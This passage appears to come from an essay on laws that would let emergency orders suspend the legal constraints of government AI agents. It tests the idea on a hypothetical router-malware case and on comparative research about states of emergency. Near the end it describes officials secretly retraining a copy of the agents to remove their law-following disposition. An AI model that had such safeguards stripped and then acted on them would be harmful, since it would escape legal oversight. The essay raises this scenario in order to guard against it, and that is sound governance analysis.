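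By 15 March the agents have cleaned 3,400 routers. The other 600 were offline, and the malware has spread to 1,400 more, so the agency asks to enter 2,000. The vote comes three days after the order expires, and the agents stay out of the routers until then. Legislators publicly debate how many routers the agents have entered, how many they damaged and what legal grounds the agency relies on. Only the list of routers is secret. In May the agency wants to continue because a second group of hackers has appeared, but too few legislators agree. The agency can still ask for warrants to delete malware.

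### Three failures

Suppose instead that the emergency is a pretext. The director wants to get into the routers of forty journalists and opposition politicians, so she adds those routers to the list of 4,000, using false evidence that they are infected. Her party holds 70% of the seats in the legislature and votes as she wishes.

If the judge checks a random sample of 100 routers, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the forty. Even then, the judge will notice the fraud only if the advocate can test the evidence, for example by asking an internet provider whether that router has contacted the hackers' servers. The order expires on time, but the majority renews it because its 70% is enough at every step. A final threshold of 80% would have blocked the third renewal, unless the majority had repealed the threshold first.

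The wording of the order protects the forty better. Law-following agents would delete malware and change the listed settings but would refuse to read a journalist's traffic, so the director gains little unless she also has the agents' disposition to follow the law switched off. On 30 August the forty learn about the entries and can sue, unless the legislature has by then extended the secrecy or granted the director immunity.

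A legislature the leader does not control is a much better safeguard. South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, amid what The Recursive describes as corruption investigations involving him and his wife. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, which overruled him.

Now suppose the emergency is real and the attack has also cut power to the capital, so the legislature cannot meet. The agents stop on 15 March while hackers are still using infected routers to attack hospitals. The law could extend the order automatically until legislators can meet, but then a government would benefit from stopping them from meeting.

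Some governments did this during the coronavirus pandemic. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) describes how Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before it declared a state of emergency. The government then argued that parliament could not meet, so parliament never confirmed the declaration, although the constitution required it to. The government of Mauritius suspended its national assembly, and Thailand's government refused its parliament's request for an extra session.

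A safer rule would let legislators vote remotely. If they still could not vote, the judge could grant one seven-day extension for routers already on the list. After that, the agency would have to rely on warrants and human staff. The law should also name a duty judge who can work while the courts are closed, since Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended court operations during the pandemic too.

A secret interpretation of the order is harder to detect. Suppose the agency's lawyers write a confidential memo arguing that permission to clean a router covers every phone and laptop connected to it, because the malware could return from them. With ten devices per router, 4,000 entries become 40,000. The judge has already ruled, and the legislators who vote for renewal think they are extending the narrower operation. Members of Congress were in a similar position when they extended Section 215, which the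 surveillance court had secretly interpreted to cover most Americans' telephone records.

An outside program that checks serial numbers would stop the agents from going beyond the listed routers. If a term needs interpretation, the law could require agents to follow only readings that the judge has approved and published. The inspector would find the extra entries afterwards if they compared the logs with the order rather than the memo.

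| Failure | Does prior approval catch it? | Does expiry? | Do growing supermajorities? | Does later review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pretext, with a loyal 70% majority | Yes, if the advocate can test the evidence | No, the majority renews | No, 70% is enough every time | Yes, but late, and only if the courts are independent |
| The same pretext, when the government also controls the judges and inspectors | No | No | No | No |
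| The government tries to continue without a legislature | Yes, if a judge is available | Yes, the agents stop | No, nobody can vote | Yes, but late |
| A necessary operation stops because the legislature cannot meet | Partly, if the judge can grant a short extension | No, expiry causes it | No, nobody can vote | No, it comes too late |
| The agency's lawyers secretly widen the order | Only if the judge must approve new readings | No, but it may shorten the misuse | No, legislators do not know | Yes, if the logs are complete |
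| The judge and the inspector accept the secret reading | No | No | No | No |
| The agency secretly runs agents without an order | No | No | No | No |

Three of these failures get past all four conditions. Two can happen only if the people who are supposed to check the agency side with it. The third requires only secrecy, because every condition depends on an order and in this case there is no order. Only someone outside the system could discover it, such as an internet provider that notices unexplained connections.

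### Whether stricter rules reduce abuse

No country has tested these conditions on AI agents, but most constitutions contain rules for declaring a state of emergency. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) collect the results of their 2015–2023 research project on those rules. They score each constitution on six points. Three measure how easily the government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other three measure what the executive gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. They then use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others, such as national income, constant.

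In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments declared emergencies after natural disasters more often where the constitution made it easier to do so. They did not find this pattern for political turmoil. Countries without constitutional emergency rules declared emergencies more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary statutes. So leaving emergency powers out of a constitution does not stop governments from using them.

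By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared an emergency over the coronavirus. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether public health or the attractions of emergency power better explained which governments did so, and concluded that political incentives explained much of the pattern. They also found that many governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown without involving parliament. South Africa's government likewise relied on its disaster statute.

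The evidence on abuse is less consistent. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them (13%) as unlawful, meaning that the government broke the constitution's rules when declaring the emergency, exceeded its powers during it or kept it going past the permitted end. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. In the 2021 working-paper version, they looked separately at 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events and found more unlawful ones where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds.

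The pandemic changed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was stronger. Unlawful behaviour was also more common where emergency rules were more permissive.

Narrow grounds appear to help, but a second vote in parliament does not, so these results do not show that strictness in general prevents or provokes abuse. One reason may be that each additional rule is another that a government can break. If two countries do the same thing without asking parliament, only the one whose constitution requires a vote has acted unlawfully. A country can therefore have few unlawful emergencies because its constitution permits almost anything.

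Cause is also hard to establish. A country with a history of coups may write strict rules because of them, and still have more abuse than a peaceful country with loose ones. The rules also tend to appear in sets. *The architecture of emergency constitutions*, a chapter by the same two economists, sorts 351 past and present constitutions into six families using 31 features. If strict approval and narrow powers usually appear together, it is hard to tell which one matters by comparing countries.

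Natural disasters offer a cleaner test, because governments don't cause them. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after they accounted for how many people each disaster affected. They inferred that executives use the powers for their own advantage rather than to save lives. But in their data, which covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, the pattern did not clearly differ between places that had declared an emergency and places that had not. This weakens their explanation, because powers that a government never invoked could hardly have caused the deaths. Greater emergency powers in a constitution may instead reflect wider weaknesses in how the country is governed.

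Their six-point index also leaves out how long an emergency may last and what majority must renew it, so it is better evidence about prior approval and the scope of emergency powers than about sunset clauses or supermajority escalators. A later finding does address duration. The more power a declaration of emergency confers, the longer a country takes to return to its previous state. A narrow suspension order should likewise be easier to end, because the agency has less to lose when it expires.

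### Different emergencies, different rules

The router law applies the same conditions to every emergency. Abiri and Guidi (2021), in *The Pandemic Constitution*, argue that this is a mistake, because lawyers designed most theories of emergency power for wars and terrorist attacks. Counterterrorism often relies on secrecy and asks little of ordinary people. A pandemic may last for years, and to control it a government needs millions of people to understand the rules and follow them willingly. They propose three principles for judges:

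1. At the start, judges should usually defer to the executive, which has to act quickly on poor information. A court that resists a frightened public may also lose authority it will need later.
2. Judges should never defer when a government restricts elections, protest or political speech. Abiri and Guidi call this "democratic vigil".
3. For other rights, judges should become stricter as time passes. Knowledge of the disease improves, the harm from restrictions builds up, and the public's early willingness to rally behind its leaders fades.

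Courts did some of this in 2020 without a theory to guide them. In March, France's Constitutional Council accepted an emergency law that parliament had passed without the required fifteen-day wait, citing only the "particular circumstances". Germany's constitutional court lifted a ban on an assembly in April, and France's highest administrative court lifted a ban on political gatherings in June.

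Suppose a health agency wants AI agents to trace infections through phone-location records, though privacy law forbids it. People know about the programme, so they can contest it more easily than the router owners can, and it may last for years. Growing scrutiny suits such a programme, except that it begins with deference, and agents could copy an entire country's location records in a day. A court that became strict six months later could order the agency to delete the copies but could not undo what the agency had learned from them, so AI agents need the closest scrutiny at the start.

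Democratic vigil carries over without this difficulty. A suspension law could exclude elections, the press, protest and the work of the legislature from every order. This would make the pretext involving the forty journalists harder to use, because the agency would have to hide their occupations from the judge and from its own agents.

Separate legal categories for each kind of emergency would also let an official choose whichever had the loosest rules. Spain's constitution already has three categories of emergency. *Global Political Logics and Mainstream Discourses on Illness* describes how the government used the mildest, the state of alarm, in March 2020. Spain had used it only once before, during an illegal strike by air traffic controllers in 2010. France had had a general state of emergency since 1955 and created a separate one for health on 23 March 2020.

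It would be safer for the conditions to depend on what the agents will do. If the work is secret or irreversible, the agency should not be allowed to start until a judge rules. If it is public and easy to undo, the first order could last longer than fourteen days. An inspector can check these facts more easily than she can decide whether a cyberattack on a hospital is a security emergency or a health emergency.

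### Having no suspension power

A legislature could also refuse to create any suspension power. Agents would then follow ordinary law in every emergency, and anyone who wanted a different result would have to change the law or get a warrant.

One argument for this is that a lawful procedure makes exceptions feel normal. Abiri and Guidi quote the law professor Mark Tushnet, who thought it better for officials to use emergency powers outside the constitution, where everyone can see that they are extraordinary, than to normalise them by explaining them as constitutional. An agency that has a form for suspension orders and staff to fill it in will find more uses for the form. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* adds that constitutions usually specify who can declare an emergency but include too little about how it must end.

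*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Like the other comparisons, this one doesn't establish cause, since a leader who already plans to weaken democracy may declare an emergency as a first step. It also concerns national emergencies, which change far more than an order about routers. Still, it is a good reason to doubt claims that a lawful emergency is safe.

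The other argument is that people can still act themselves. If repairing a router by hand takes twenty minutes, forty technicians working eight hours a day could repair 4,000 in a little over four days. If all the routers needed the same change, the technicians could send it with ordinary software instead of an AI agent. The technicians would also need legal authority, or would have to break the law openly and answer for it, as Gross proposed. Meanwhile, the agents could do the lawful part of the work, such as identifying infected routers, contacting owners and preparing warrant applications for a judge.

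This works less well for a larger attack. If 400,000 routers each needed a different repair, the same technicians would take about 417 working days. An absolute bar could then leave hospitals exposed for months, even if every legislator and judge wanted the agents to help. The legislature could pass a narrow law for that attack, but only if it could meet.

Officials might also ignore the bar by claiming an exception that the constitution does not contain. According to *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark*, Danish law recognises an unwritten principle of "constitutional necessity", which courts developed in cases from the German occupation during the Second World War. It allows measures that the constitution would otherwise forbid, without a formal declaration, when the state and its institutions face a very serious threat. A minister whose agents refused to stop a nationwide attack could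 make a similar argument and order technicians to retrain a copy of the agents in secret. She would sign no order, submit no list to a judge and give the owners no notice.

A suspension law would give that minister a lawful alternative and leave a record of what she did. It would do much less to restrain the director who wants to spy on forty journalists, because she would prefer secrecy even if a lawful procedure existed. The argument from secret removal therefore depends on how many officials would rather obey the law if it let them act in time. No study has counted them, but the FBI's repeated use of warrants against malware suggests that agencies will use a lawful procedure if it is quick enough.

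A legislature can also separate the legal power to suspend a constraint from the technical power to switch off the agents' disposition to follow the law. In the router example, the agents enter because a valid order has made the entry lawful, so nobody needs an off-switch. The legislature could make it a crime to build or use one and still allow suspension orders for listed acts. This would not stop a government from secretly retraining a copy of the agents. But officials could no longer claim that they had kept an off-switch for lawful emergencies, and an inspector who found one would have proof of a crime.
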